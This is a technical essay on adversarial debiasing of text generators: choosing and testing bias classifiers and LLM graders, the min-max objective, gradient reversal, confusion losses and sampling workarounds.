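Suppose a user asks the generator why wildfires in California have become worse. A good answer mentions hotter and drier conditions due to climate change, along with decades of unburnt brush and houses built close to forests. Let the bias penalty be one bit minus the entropy of the classifier's answer, so that it is zero when the classifier gives each label 50% and one bit when it is certain. The penalty is 0.28 bits for the good answer and 0.005 bits for an answer that covers only the brush and the houses. Everything in both answers is accurate,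 and the task loss may barely distinguish them, so with a large enough trade-off weight λ the generator learns to explain wildfires without mentioning climate change. Being fairer about climate policy wouldn't lower the penalty, because the classifier can't detect that. If the classifier had also learned to associate border crime with the label "right", the generator could instead lower the penalty by keeping the climate sentence and adding an irrelevant one about border crime.

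The remedy is to match topics. With 50 climate articles from each side, the word "climate" alone doesn't predict the side, so the classifier has to rely on how the articles treat the subject. Matching can also be used to test the classifier, by giving it pairs of articles about the same event, one from each side, and checking whether it can still tell which is which. A classifier that relied on the word "climate" would get half of them right.

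A reasonable objection to topic-matched training is that it misses the slant that comes from the media's choice of topics. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, scored 408,464 episodes from six American stations. ABC, CBS and NBC came out close to neutral, partly because they gave about 75% of their airtime to crime and to a catch-all category that included weather and sport. This matters less for a chatbot, since the user normally picks the topic. But the chatbot still chooses which facts to mention, and matching on the broad topic leaves some of that choice visible to the classifier, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

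### The party of the speaker

The speaker's party is an undisputed label for parliamentary speeches. But it describes the speaker, so it reflects their job and manner of speaking as well as their beliefs.

*Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech* (Hirst, Riabinin and Graham, 2010) describes an earlier classifier that distinguished liberal from conservative US senators with up to 94% accuracy. Its training data included speeches by 44 of the 50 senators in its test, so it may have learned their personal styles. Its accuracy fell as low as 52% on moderate senators.

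Hirst and colleagues made sure that no speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. On question period in Canadian debates from 1997 to 2000, when the Liberals governed, their classifier still reached 96.9% accuracy, against 65.5% for always answering "Liberal". But it had largely learned to separate answers from questions. The words that most strongly indicated a Liberal included "hon" and "member", because ministers answering a question refer to the person who asked it as "the hon. member" for some constituency. For the Conservatives, they included "why" and "prime", from questions to the Prime Minister.

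Hirst and colleagues trained a classifier on one Parliament and tested it on another, in which the parties had swapped government and opposition, and found that its performance "completely disintegrates". The word "prime" now marked the Liberals. Climate words marked both parties in the later Parliament: "kyoto", after the climate treaty, marked the Liberals in opposition, and "greenhouse" marked the governing Conservatives. Training a generator to confuse a classifier that relies on these words would push it to avoid naming the treaty and the gases it covers.

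A trainer can now check whether a left–right classifier is detecting ideology rather than membership of government or opposition, without waiting for an election. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues, 2024) labels speeches from 29 parliaments separately for each. The classifier should keep its accuracy when all the test speeches come from the opposition.

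Even a good party classifier may be useless on a chatbot's answers. When Dutta and colleagues used the standard method of training on words from congressional speeches, the scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the benchmark in Congress but only 0.225 with people's ratings of television news. *The Congressional Classification Challenge Domain Specificity and Partisan Intensity* also reports that party is easy to predict, but the scores reveal very little about who is more liberal or conservative within a party. So a text with a 95% probability of being "Republican" isn't necessarily more extreme than one at 70%, and may just contain more of the party's stock phrases.

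### Dialect, gendered words and names

Datasets of ordinary people's writing rarely state the author's race, so some researchers infer it partly from dialect, as with the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used. Such a label measures how someone writes, so it can misclassify a Black author who writes standard English as white. A classifier trained on these labels penalises the generator for producing African American English. The generator could then stop using the dialect entirely but still give Black users worse advice.

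Two comparisons separate dialect from race. In the first, people who use both dialects write the same message in each. If the classifier's prediction changes, it is responding to dialect, because the author is the same. In the second, authors who have stated their race write in the same dialect about the same topic. If the classifier's accuracy is near chance, it had little besides dialect to use.

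For gender, a trainer can make almost perfect labels by swapping "he" and "she" in a prompt and recording which version produced each reply. However, the classifier can take a shortcut by detecting gendered words in the replies, and the easiest way for the generator to evade it would be to stop using those words without changing its tone.

Masking removes most explicit gender cues. The trainer replaces names, pronouns and words such as "wife" with neutral placeholders, then trains and tests the classifier again. If accuracy drops from 97% to 58%, the remaining 8 points above chance come from tone and content, which are worth penalising, although some of that content may be accurate, such as a mention of pregnancy. Names also hint at age and ethnicity, so a test that swaps "Emily" for "Jamal" changes the implied ethnicity as well as the gender.

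The method also applies to politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares chatbots' answers about rival countries, hides the countries' names from its grading model to test whether its scores favour one country. Hiding the names hardly changed the scores.

### Scores from a grading language model

The newest source of labels is a language model that reads each text and scores its slant according to written instructions. It doesn't need to know a text's outlet or its author's party, so it can score a chatbot's answers directly. But the score depends on the instructions. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) tests this by having four models rate 300 articles under 24 definitions of bias, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A trainer can run a smaller version of this test with two or three plausible definitions, and should worry if the ranking of texts changes.

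*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites findings that graders favor longer answers of similar quality, and answers with specific details such as citations. A generator could exploit the preference for length by padding its answers. A test for this is to add neutral sentences to an answer, or trim it without losing content, and check that the score stays the same.

Party names can shift the score too. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), language models labelled political statements with and without the name of an Austrian party attached. They rated the same statement more positively with the name of the Greens or the centre-left SPÖ attached, and more negatively with that of the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ. In an earlier experiment with human coders, only the names of the Greens and the FPÖ made a difference. Scoring the same text with party names masked would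 show whether they affect the classifier.

Information about the author can also shift a model's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on contested topics. With no author given, average agreement was above 90% whichever model had written the statements. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered all four models' ratings, and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner fell most. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The study measured agreement, and slant scores might shift less.

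Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar with AI authorship in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models judged sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. They scored a set higher when its label named them as the author, even if the label was false. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. Withholding a text's source from the grader is therefore a simple fix.

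### How far graders agree with people

In the best published result, Dutta and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score television segments of about 800 words on a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), and three trained assistants scored 250 of them. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' average. Its weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 with the assistants, compared with 0.88 among the assistants themselves. GPT-4o did as well on programmes that aired after its training data ended, so the result doesn't depend on its having seen the programmes in training. Four other models, including Grok and DeepSeek, agreed with people about equally well.

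Chatbot answers are harder to classify. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three grading models with three people on 100 answers, deliberately chosen from the kind on which its graders disagreed most. The correlation was 0.626, so the panel's scores account for about 39% of the variation in people's. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), a grader labeled a model's replies as supporting or opposing a politician's post. Human checkers accepted 31 of 35 labels for direct replies and 28 of 35 for comments on a quoted post. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate for the comments could be anywhere from about 64% to 90%.

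Part of the gap between the television and chatbot results is probably statistical. Fox News and MSNBC are far apart, so a grader can get a high correlation by sorting obvious cases. Adversarial training pushes a generator's answers towards the middle, where the differences are small and graders are least reliable. A correlation measured on partisan television is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well a grader will work in the final stages of training.

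Agreement among graders is easier to get than accuracy, and less useful. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok, GPT and Claude models as graders and found a kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. The graders also scored three control answers on a scale where positive means left. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, with very little spread. Either the balanced answer leaned slightly left or all three graders scored it too far left, and adding similar graders couldn't settle which. If the graders were wrong, a generator rewarded for scoring zero would end up right of centre.

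Graders from the same company also agree more than graders from different companies. When Anthropic compared the overall even-handedness scores that graders gave to various models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with Claude Opus 4.1's and of 0.86 with GPT-5's. Sonnet and GPT-5 may also have graded on different scales. Sonnet's grades came from the probabilities it gave to possible verdicts and GPT-5's from the verdict it wrote out, so Anthropic could not set exactly the same confidence threshold for both. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) sensibly trained with one company's grader, which compared answers with deliberately slanted references, and evaluated with another's.

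Grading every answer during training can be slow and expensive. To avoid this, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score 86,131 segments, then trained a small neural network on those scores to rate the other 3.4 million. A trainer could build a fast bias classifier the same way, but it would reproduce the grader's mistakes and probably add some of its own.

### Several sides, or none

A left–right classifier places every text on a single scale, which suits American news better than texts from countries with many parties. Osman and colleagues, who cover 23 countries, compare ruling and opposition blocs instead, though this brings back the problem Hirst and colleagues found. A classifier can also use one label per party. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026), the best-predicted parties had F1 scores of only about 60%. Removing the shortest speeches,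 which were mostly procedural phrases that gave little sign of the speaker's party, improved the scores.

With several parties, the penalty should count information about the text's political side, even when the classifier can't distinguish between parties on that side. Suppose there are four equally common parties, two on each side, and the classifier is certain the text came from one of the two left parties but can't tell which. Uncertainty has fallen from 2 bits to 1 because the text reveals its political side.

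In a two-label classifier, a score near 50% can mean that the text is balanced, that it isn't political, or that it is unlike anything in the training data. Non-political text can also get a confident label. When Volf and Simko ran a detector of political content on a large set of news articles with outlet ratings, it classed about two-thirds as non-political, and they read examples to confirm that most of these were non-political. A classifier trained on such data learns to distinguish left-wing outlets' sports pages from right-wing ones, and may then penalise a generator for non-political text such as football reports.

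Baly and colleagues use the "centre" label for articles with a centrist position, so it doesn't fit text with no political position. It is better to filter out non-political text first and apply the penalty only to the rest. Detecting whether a text is political is much easier than detecting which side it takes. The models Volf and Simko trained to detect political text still averaged F1 scores above 90 on unfamiliar datasets. Volf and Simko also suggest a "mixed" label or separate scores for how far a text supports each side. Separate scores would distinguish an answer that argues both sides well from one that argues neither.

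### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the texts to which it gives a 70% probability of being left, 70% should be left:

$$P(Z=\text{left}\mid q(x)=p)=p.$$

Calibration matters more in training than in ordinary classification, because the penalty depends on the classifier's probability, not just its predicted label. Many classifiers are overconfident. The best detector of political text that Volf and Simko tested had a confidence above 0.99 in 90% of cases. If its confidence were calibrated, it would be wrong on at most about 6% of texts, but it was wrong on 9.6%.

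An overconfident classifier gives the generator little reward for partial improvement. Suppose the classifier converts a raw score $s$ into a probability of "left" by $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and a revision lowers $s$ from 8 to 6. The probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975, a difference that could easily be smaller than the random variation between answers. The usual fix is to divide $s$ by a constant $T$, chosen to make the probabilities fit a separate set of labelled texts. With $T=4$, the same revision lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.82. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change which label is more probable, so accuracy stays the same. The labelled texts should include the generator's own output, since a classifier calibrated on newspapers may give badly wrong probabilities for chatbot answers.

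### Groups that intersect

Li and colleagues used a separate adversary for each of age, sex and country, but separate classifiers can miss bias against a combination of traits. For example, a generator might write curt replies about Black women and white men, and warm replies about white women and Black men, with all four groups equally common. Half the replies about each gender and each race would be curt, so tone wouldn't help a classifier that predicts only gender or only race. But a classifier that predicts both together could use tone to narrow each reply down to two of the four groups, and would be right 50% of the time instead of 25%.

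Classifiers that label race and party separately can miss patterns that partly cancel across combinations of the two, though complete cancellation is unlikely. A joint label for each combination solves this but makes the groups smaller. If a combination makes up 2% of 5,000 texts, the classifier has only 100 examples of it, and some must be kept for testing. Race and party also overlap in the United States, so a classifier can use dialect or names to predict party. A trainer who wants to remove political slant should check the classifier's accuracy within each racial group. Otherwise, the generator may learn to change how it writes about Black people because doing so makes its text less likely to be classified as Democratic.

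### Checklist before training against a classifier

1. Write down what the label literally records, such as "published by one of these ten websites", and decide whether the generator should really hide that.
2. Test on outlets, speakers and datasets that were absent from training. Reject the classifier if it doesn't clearly beat always guessing the commonest label.
3. Train a crude classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, such as topic words or length. If it does nearly as well, the full classifier may be using little else.
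4. Run topic-matched pairs, mask names and parties, and pad or trim answers. Scores should not move when the slant stays the same.
5. Include recipes, encyclopedia entries and answers that people on both sides consider balanced. None should incur much of a penalty.
6. Have people from each side label a few hundred of the generator's own answers, mostly close cases. Check agreement, calibration and error rates on these, including for combined groups.
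7. Set aside a second classifier with a different source of labels, and never train against it.

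## The min-max objective, step by step

A bias classifier that passes these checks can serve as the generator's adversary. One formula covers the training of both models:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{cls}}(\theta,\phi).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $\phi$ for the classifier's. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the task loss, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, $E[-\ln q_\phi(Z\mid X)]$, when it predicts the protected attribute $Z$ from the generator's text $X$. The logarithm is now natural, as is usual in training code, so losses are in nats instead of bits (one bit is about 0.693 nats).

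The objective trains the two models against each other. The max applies only to $\phi$, and the task loss doesn't depend on $\phi$, so changing the classifier can raise the expression only by lowering $L_{\text{cls}}$, which means predicting the group better. The min applies to $\theta$, and changing the generator can lower the expression either by improving its performance on the task or by raising $L_{\text{cls}}$. If the minus sign were a plus, training the generator would lower $L_{\text{cls}}$ instead, and the generated text would reveal the group more and more clearly.

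Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) wrote the objective in this form in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*. They worked on particle physics and wanted a classifier whose output didn't depend on poorly known experimental conditions. Recent papers use nearly the same formula. *FedAU2* (2025) uses it to hide users' gender or age in a recommender system. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses it for a hate-speech detector, with an adversary that predicts which group a post targets.

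### What the penalty measures

Suppose the generator stays as it is while the classifier trains until it can't improve any further. For a text $x$, let $p(z\mid x)$ be the true share of group $z$ among the cases that produce that text. The classifier's expected loss on $x$ splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_z p(z\mid x)\ln q_\phi(z\mid x)=H(Z\mid X=x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

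The first part is the uncertainty about the group that remains after reading the text, which no classifier can remove. The second is the classifier's own error, and it is zero only if the classifier reports the true shares. Averaged over all texts, the best possible classifier's loss is therefore the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$. Substituting this into the objective leaves a problem for the generator alone:

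$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\lambda H(Z\mid X)\;=\;\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\, I(X;Z)-\lambda H(Z).$$

The mutual information between text and group, $I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)$, measures how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about the group. The generator can't affect $H(Z)$, which depends only on how common the groups are. Against the best possible classifier, the penalty is therefore λ times the mutual information, plus a constant.

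For a numerical example, take a chatbot with only two replies, A and B, and two groups of 100 users. It sends A to 80 users in group 1 and 40 in group 2, and B to everyone else. Of the 120 users who get A, two-thirds belong to group 1. Of the 80 who get B, a quarter do. The best classifier reports exactly these probabilities. If it guesses group 1 after A and group 2 after B, it is right for 80 + 60 = 140 of the 200 users, or 70%. The entropy is 0.637 nats for a split of two-thirds to one-third and 0.562 nats for a quarter to three-quarters, so the classifier's loss is

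$$0.6\times 0.637+0.4\times 0.562\approx 0.607\text{ nats}.$$

Guessing without reading the reply gives a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats. The difference, about 0.086 nats, is the information that the reply reveals about the group.

If the chatbot instead sends A to 60 users in each group, either reply leaves the odds at 50–50. The best classifier is then right half the time, its loss is 0.693 nats, and the leak is zero. The chatbot still sends A to 120 users in total. The only change is that the reply no longer depends on the user's group.

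The 40-point gap in who received reply A produced a leak of only 0.086 nats. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) prove in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that mutual information limits the demographic-parity gap of any yes-or-no decision based on a representation. The same reasoning applies to text, but the limit tightens slowly as the leak shrinks. For two equally common groups, a leak of 0.01 nats still allows a gap of about 14 points.

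Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, derive a minimum error rate for any attacker who has no other information about the group. With $H$ as the conditional entropy in bits, the rate is

$$\frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}.$$

This guarantee is valid but loose. For the 80/40 chatbot, it means that an attacker must be wrong at least 16% of the time, whereas the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time. For the 60/60 chatbot, the guaranteed minimum is only 19%, and the true figure is 50%.

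All of this assumes the best possible classifier. A weaker one has a higher loss than $H(Z\mid X)$ because of its own errors, so it understates how much information about $Z$ the text leaks. The generator can then reduce its penalty either by removing that information or by changing the text so that this particular classifier makes more mistakes.

### Gradient reversal and alternating updates

Trainers commonly solve the objective in one of two ways. The first uses the gradient reversal layer of Ganin and Lempitsky, which flips the sign of the training signal coming back from the classifier. In the pseudocode below, the encoder produces the model's internal representation, and the task head turns it into an answer.

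```
# Gradient reversal
for each batch of inputs, task answers y and groups z:
    h         = encoder(input)
    task_loss = cross_entropy(task_head(h), y)
    cls_loss  = cross_entropy(classifier(reverse(h)), z)
    take one gradient step to lower task_loss + cls_loss

# reverse(h): forward pass, return h unchanged
#             backward pass, multiply the gradient by -λ
```

The last line of the loop has a plus sign because the reversal layer supplies the minus sign. Papers often print both versions, as Talukdar and colleagues do, and the two are consistent. But a programmer who copies the plus sign and leaves out the reversal layer will train the encoder to reveal the group.

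The second way is to train the models in turns.

```
# Alternating updates
repeat:
    K times:
        draw a batch and freeze the generator
        step the classifier to lower cls_loss
    draw a new batch and freeze the classifier
    step the generator to lower task_loss - λ × cls_loss
```

The number K controls how close the classifier gets to its optimum before the generator is updated again. Louppe and colleagues argue that if K is large enough for the classifier to reach its optimum each time, and the generator's updates are small enough, training should end with an output that is both as accurate as possible and independent of $Z$, provided such an output exists. They had no proof for a limited K, which is what everyone uses in practice. If the correct answer itself depends on $Z$, no such output exists, so any solution gives up some accuracy or some independence.

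Gradient reversal is faster because a single backward pass updates everything. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used it in *HypoNLI* to remove shortcuts from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and they also describe it as easier to optimise. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) instead reports that alternating updates made training more stable in some early experiments. It changed the generator's loss at the same time, so the alternating updates may not have been the reason. The main argument for alternating is that the trainer can give the classifier as many extra steps as it needs. Both versions send a gradient from the classifier back into the generator, but sampling words blocks that gradient.

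### A step that never helps the adversary

Zhang and colleagues changed the step that updates the main model, which they call the predictor. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $a$ the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. At each step the predictor moves in the direction opposite to

$$g-\frac{g\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a-\alpha a.$$

The first term lowers the task loss. The middle term is the projection of the task gradient onto the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it removes the part of the task gradient that would raise or lower the adversary's loss. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and α has the same role as λ.

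Suppose the predictor has two weights, the task gradient is (3, 1), the adversary's gradient is (1, 0), and α = 1. Without the projection, the combined gradient is (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1). Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the first weight falls, and the adversary's loss falls with it. The penalty was supposed to raise that loss, but the task gradient on the first weight is three times as large as the penalty's. Subtracting the projection, (3, 0), as well gives (−1, 1), so the first weight and the adversary's loss both rise.

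This protection can interfere with the task. In the example, the step lowers the task loss without the projection but raises it with the projection. The projection also changes what the weight α means. Under the ordinary objective, training can settle at a point where any further reduction in task loss would be offset by an equal increase in the penalty. The projected update continues past that point until the adversary's gradient vanishes, so in principle α affects how quickly the predictor loses information about $Z$, but not how much it loses.

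#### From demographic parity to conditional parity

The adversary's inputs determine which kind of parity the predictor learns. If the adversary receives only the prediction $\hat Y$, the target is demographic parity. If it also receives the correct answer $Y$, the target is equalized odds. If it is trained only on cases with one particular correct answer, such as actual high earners, the target is parity among those cases alone.

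The extra input works because it gives the adversary the legitimate information directly. In the census test data, women are 33% of people but 15% of high earners. An adversary with no information about a person has a loss of 0.636 nats if it predicts the overall shares of women and men. Adding the person's true income bracket lowers the loss to 0.612, whatever the predictor does. The predictor is penalized only for information its output adds beyond that, so the output can still reflect the difference in base rates.

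The same trick applies to generated text, but the extra input must not reveal the group by itself. If the classifier sees the user's whole message and the message says "she", it can predict gender perfectly without reading the reply. The reply then can't improve the classifier's predictions, so the penalty no longer discourages biased replies.

#### The guarantees and their assumptions

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions. The first assumes that the adversary's loss is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights (shaped like a bowl) and concave in the predictor's (shaped like a dome). It also assumes that some setting of the predictor's weights produces the same output for everyone, and that both models converge. Under these assumptions, the adversary does exactly as well as it would by ignoring the prediction. If it did worse, its training could move it towards ignoring the prediction,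 and if it did better, the predictor's training could move towards the constant output.

The second proposition drops the conditions on shape and assumes instead that the adversary is the best possible one and that its loss equals $H(Z)$. The prediction is then independent of $Z$, which is demographic parity. If it weren't, $H(Z\mid\hat Y)$ would be below $H(Z)$, and the best adversary would reach that lower loss. The third proposition gives the adversary the correct answer $Y$ as an extra input. By the same argument, the predictor satisfies equalized odds if the adversary's loss can't go below $H(Z\mid Y)$.

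The paper acknowledges that most neural networks violate the assumptions about shape. The assumption of an optimal adversary is the bigger problem in practice, because Elazar and Goldberg found that an adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while information about the protected attribute remains. The propositions extend to limited adversaries, but with weaker conclusions. For example, a linear adversary can rule out only linear relationships. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer also satisfies all three propositions, so they don't show that the debiased model is useful.

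#### A negative weight on the group

A toy example in the same paper shows what independence can require. Each simulated person belongs to group $r$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and has a hidden trait $v$ that is 1 higher on average in group 1. The model receives $r$ and a noisy measurement $u$ of the trait. It has to predict whether a second noisy measurement, $w$, is above zero:

$$v\sim N(r,1),\qquad u,w\sim N(v,1),\qquad y=1\text{ if }w>0.$$

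Ordinary training produced a model close to $\sigma(0.7u+0.7r)$, where $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability. Training with an adversary that tried to predict the group label $r$ produced $\sigma(0.6u-0.6r+0.6)$. Deleting $r$ from the inputs wouldn't have been enough, because $u$ is also higher on average in group 1. The negative weight on $r$ subtracts that difference, and $u-r$ has the same distribution in both groups.

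For two people with the same measurement, $u=1$, the probabilities that $y=1$ work out as follows.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 66% | 79% |
| Ordinary model | 67% | 80% |
| Debiased model | 77% | 65% |

The debiased model puts the two people in the wrong order. In this simulation, group membership is real evidence about the outcome, and demographic parity forces the model to remove its effect from the predictions. If the measurement were instead inflated by 1 for group 1, with no difference in the underlying trait, the same correction would make the predictions more accurate. The adversary receives only predictions and groups, so it can't distinguish an unfair measurement from a real difference.

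#### Word analogies and incomes

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on analogy completion with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the ordinary model's first four answers were "nurse", "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". After debiasing, they were "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist". "Nurse" stayed because it was already the closest word to "doctor" in these vectors. The debiased model still completed "man is to woman as he is to" with "she", so it dropped some stereotypes and kept an accurate gendered pair, as a trainer would want a text generator to do. But the paper reports no overall accuracy for the analogies, so these examples illustrate the method without measuring how well it works.

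The census experiment is better evidence. Before debiasing, the model missed 44.9% of high-earning women and 36.7% of high-earning men, a gap of 8.2 points, which debiasing cut to 1.1. The gap in wrong high-income predictions fell from 6.7 points to 0.5. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant, but the test included only 590 high-earning women, so the true gap in missed high earners could still be about five points.

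Error rates can be equal for both sexes and still be high. Zhang and colleagues' debiased model missed about 44% of high-earning women and about 44% of high-earning men. An earlier adversarial method from Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, left wider gaps between the sexes but missed only 8.2% of high-earning women and 15.2% of high-earning men.

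Zhang and colleagues' first attempts got stuck and often ended closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. They solved this by raising α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size, but they still describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy".

### Raising the classifier's loss or pushing it to 50%

In the min-max objective, the generator's reward for confusing the classifier can keep rising after the classifier is reduced to guessing. A classifier that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that is unsure, so the generator gains more by reversing the signal than by removing it. In the two-reply chatbot example, suppose the classifier has learned the 80/40 pattern and then stays frozen while the generator changes. The third column below shows the loss that the generator tries to raise under the ordinary objective.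 The fourth shows an alternative, the confusion loss, which the generator tries to lower. It is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and a 50–50 split.

| Share sent reply A (group 1 / group 2) | True leak | Frozen classifier's loss (generator raises) | Confusion loss (generator lowers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 0.086 | 0.607 | 0.786 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 40% / 80% | 0.086 | 0.965 | 0.786 |
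| 0% / 100% | 0.693 | 1.242 | 0.795 |
| 100% / 100% | 0 | 0.752 | 0.752 |

All figures are in nats. Raising the frozen classifier's loss moves the generator past the fair 60/60 solution to the worst row, where group 1 always gets B and group 2 always gets A, so a new classifier would identify the group correctly every time. If the classifier were fully retrained after every small change, this strategy would fail, because the loss would drop as soon as the pattern reversed. With only a few classifier updates per round, the generator can reverse the pattern, then reverse it again once the classifier has adapted.

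The confusion loss depends only on the text, not on who received it, so it doesn't reward the reversal or favour 60/60 over 80/40. It favours whichever reply is more ambiguous to the classifier, which here means sending A to everyone. That removes the leak, but the model then never uses B.

The two losses also produce gradients of different sizes at different points in training. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true group. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the raw score (logit) used to compute $q$. It includes a third option, in which the generator minimises the classifier's cross-entropy with the two group labels swapped.

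| Classifier's probability for the true group | Raise the loss ($1-q$) | Swap the labels ($q$) | Push to 50% ($q-0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 down | 0.99 down | 0.49 down |
| 50% | 0.50 down | 0.50 down | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 down | 0.10 down | 0.40 up |

Raising the classifier's loss gives the generator almost no gradient when the classifier is confident and right, which is when the generator most needs one. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that the gradient vanishes because the classifier learns quickly at first. Swapping the labels gives a stronger gradient early on, but it keeps lowering the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label even after that probability reaches 50%. Tzeng and colleagues warn that if the text or representations of both groups are changing, the classifier "can simply flip the sign of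 its prediction", and training oscillates. Only the confusion loss has no gradient at 50% and raises the probability again if it falls below that.

With three or more groups, the classifier's loss also fails to measure everything a prediction reveals about the group. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares two predictions for a case whose true group is the first of three: (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The loss is the same for both because it depends only on the first number, but the first prediction reveals more. The paper's method instead maximises the entropy of the whole prediction, which drives it towards equal probabilities. This method also lets a trainer use examples without group labels when updating the main model.

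In a minimal game with one weight per model, Roy and Boddeti found that raising the loss could make the weights circle the solution without reaching it, while maximising entropy converged. With a slightly different classifier, both methods converged. On photographs of faces, models trained with either method identified the person 89% of the time. An attacker could tell which of five directions the light came from with 57% accuracy after training that raised the loss and 40% after training that maximised entropy. On census data, the attacker predicted sex with 67.7% accuracy after the first kind of training and 65.5% after the second. About two-thirds of the people in that dataset are men, so neither figure shows much leakage and the difference between them means little.

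Other results are less favourable. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared gradient reversal with a confusion loss for trained agents and found gradient reversal generally more effective. Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from swapping labels. Maximising entropy is still used, for instance in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025), but the experiments don't establish that it is always better. The case for it is strongest when the classifier updates slowly, because a model can fool an outdated classifier by reversing the signal it relies on instead of removing it.

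A 50% target is also wrong if the groups aren't equally common. The best classifier's probabilities must average to each group's true share, so if 62% of users are women, it can't output 50% for every text. The right target is 62%, the probability it would give without seeing the text. With conditional parity, the target should be the group's share among cases with the same value of the permitted variable, such as the 15% of high earners who are women.

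## Training a text generator against a classifier that keeps learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. A small change to the model's weights shifts these probabilities slightly but rarely changes which token is drawn. If the probability of "jealous" falls from 40% to 39.9%, for example, the draw nearly always comes out the same and the bias classifier receives an identical reply. Very occasionally the draw switches to another word. The classifier's loss therefore stays flat except for sudden jumps, and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

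Zhang and colleagues' income model avoided this problem by passing its adversary a probability. A text generator instead makes twenty random draws to write a twenty-token reply, and each draw changes the probabilities for the next.

### Getting a training signal past the sampled word

One workaround gives the classifier a blurred version of the text. Gumbel-Softmax replaces each drawn token with a mixture in which token $i$ has the share

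$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ln p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ln p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $g_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. Picking the token with the largest $\ln p_i+g_i$ samples exactly from the model's probabilities. The formula replaces that single pick with weights across all tokens that add up to 1, which a gradient can pass through.

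Suppose "jealous" has a probability of 60% and "great" 40%, and the noise is 0.2 and 1.0. A real draw would pick "great". At τ = 1, the classifier instead receives a blend of the two word vectors, 60% "great" and 40% "jealous". The share of "great" rises to 79% at τ = 0.3 and 98% at τ = 0.1. At high temperatures, the classifier scores blends that readers never see, and the generator can learn to exploit them. Lowering the temperature brings the blends closer to real words but makes the gradients erratic, tiny for most draws and huge for a few. The classifier also has to accept blended vectors, which rules out a commercial grading model that only takes text.

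Policy gradients, the basis of much reinforcement learning, avoid differentiating through the classifier at all. The generator writes a complete reply $y$ to a message $x$, the classifier's verdict goes into a reward $R(y)$, and training follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=E\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

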